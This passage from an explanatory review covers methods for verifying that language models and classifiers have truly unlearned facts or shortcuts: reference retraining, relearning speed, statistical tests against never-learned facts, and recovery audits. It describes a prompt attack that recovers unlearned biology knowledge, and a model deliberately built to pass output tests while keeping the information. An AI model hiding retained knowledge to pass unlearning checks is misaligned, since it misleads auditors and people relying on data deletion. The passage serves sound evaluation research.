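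Some abilities have no natural reference. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* gives the example of edge detection, which a network could learn from almost any picture, so leaving out a specific set of pictures would not produce a network without it. A shortcut is easier because the developer can keep both the cue and the label in the data and change how often they occur together.

### When nobody can train the reference

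Yong and colleagues' ten reference networks took just under one GPU-hour in total, but repeating the pretraining of a frontier language model would take far too much compute. Repeating only the fine-tuning, as Gulati and Wunder did, gives no reference for anything the model learned in pretraining.

Another substitute is to compare items within the same model. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compares how fast a model relearns associations it had learned before with how fast it learns matched new ones. The previously learned associations had an average advantage of 0.170 nats. But this advantage could have come from more practice with the questions, regardless of which answers the model had learned. To check this, the experiment included questions that the model had previously learned to answer wrongly. These had no advantage (−0.002 nats), so the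 benefit came from having learned the right answer.

Yang and Yeung use never-learned facts in a similar way. They taught small language models invented facts, made the models unlearn some of them, and compared these with invented facts that the models had never seen. For each fact i, they calculated

Δᵢ = loss of the unlearned model on fact i − loss of the base model on fact i,

using wordings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning. The base model knows neither set, so its loss corrects for some facts being easier to guess. If Δ is consistently lower for the forgotten facts than for the never-learned ones, the model still knows something about them.

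This test needs enough control facts. With four forgotten facts and four controls, there are only 70 ways to choose which four of the eight facts rank lowest, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 unlearned models at a time and needed a p-value of 1/400 to reject any of them. With four controls, the test could never reject a model, however much it retained. With 16 controls, there are 4,845 ways to choose the four lowest, and the test rejected 498 of 820 unlearned models.

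Yang and Yeung also ran the test on models whose history they knew. It rejected the model that still had the facts in all 45 combinations of model and random seed, and accepted the retrained reference in 44. A stricter set of fixed thresholds accepted the reference in only one of 45. But passing the test doesn't show that a model is equivalent to one that never learned the facts. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28% could be shown to be within 0.93 nats of such a model.

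On TOFU, the test rejected every unlearned model. Yang and Yeung attribute this to the facts themselves, because never-learned facts can't show what level of knowledge to expect on that benchmark. They recommend that evaluators report "uncertified" in such cases.

Comparing relearning speed with that of a new network trained from random weights is a weaker test. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for networks that had lost some rules of an artificial grammar. For a while after the rules disappeared from their output, the networks relearned the higher-level rules faster than a new network learned them. They relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly because training first had to undo the suppression, so slow relearning doesn't prove that a rule was removed. The comparison also can't separate knowledge of the deleted rules from everything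 else a trained network has learned, and the paper's results come from only one random seed.

An attack can fail because the model no longer has the information or because the tester didn't try hard enough to recover it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much private information the best available audit can recover, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's vulnerability because more computing or a better method might recover more. A useful report would therefore include the number of examples and training steps, the range of settings tried, and how the same attack performed on a model known to have kept the information.

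### When a cheaper test is enough

Yong and colleagues accept that tests of the output may be enough for the many users who will only ever see a model's answers, but they want stronger tests for models with public weights and for audits of data deletion.

For a bird classifier that runs on the developer's own servers, the first three tests cover most of what users need: measuring worst-group accuracy, changing only the cue, and searching for other cues and contexts. These tests don't require a reference model. The developer would have to repeat them after every update, since later training could bring the shortcut back.

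Output tests should still cover the ways people will use the model. Feng and colleagues tested the 100-token prompt attack on an unlearned language model with biology questions. The model scored 53.9% when it had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. The attack therefore seems to recover a great deal in the multiple-choice format and almost nothing in written answers.

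An output test can't show how a model avoids the unwanted answers. Yang and Yeung built a model that subtracted 10 from the scores of the forgotten answers, and it passed all their output tests in 12 of 45 cases. This repair may be acceptable if users can only send questions and it also works for wordings nobody tested, but users who can download the weights can remove the subtraction.
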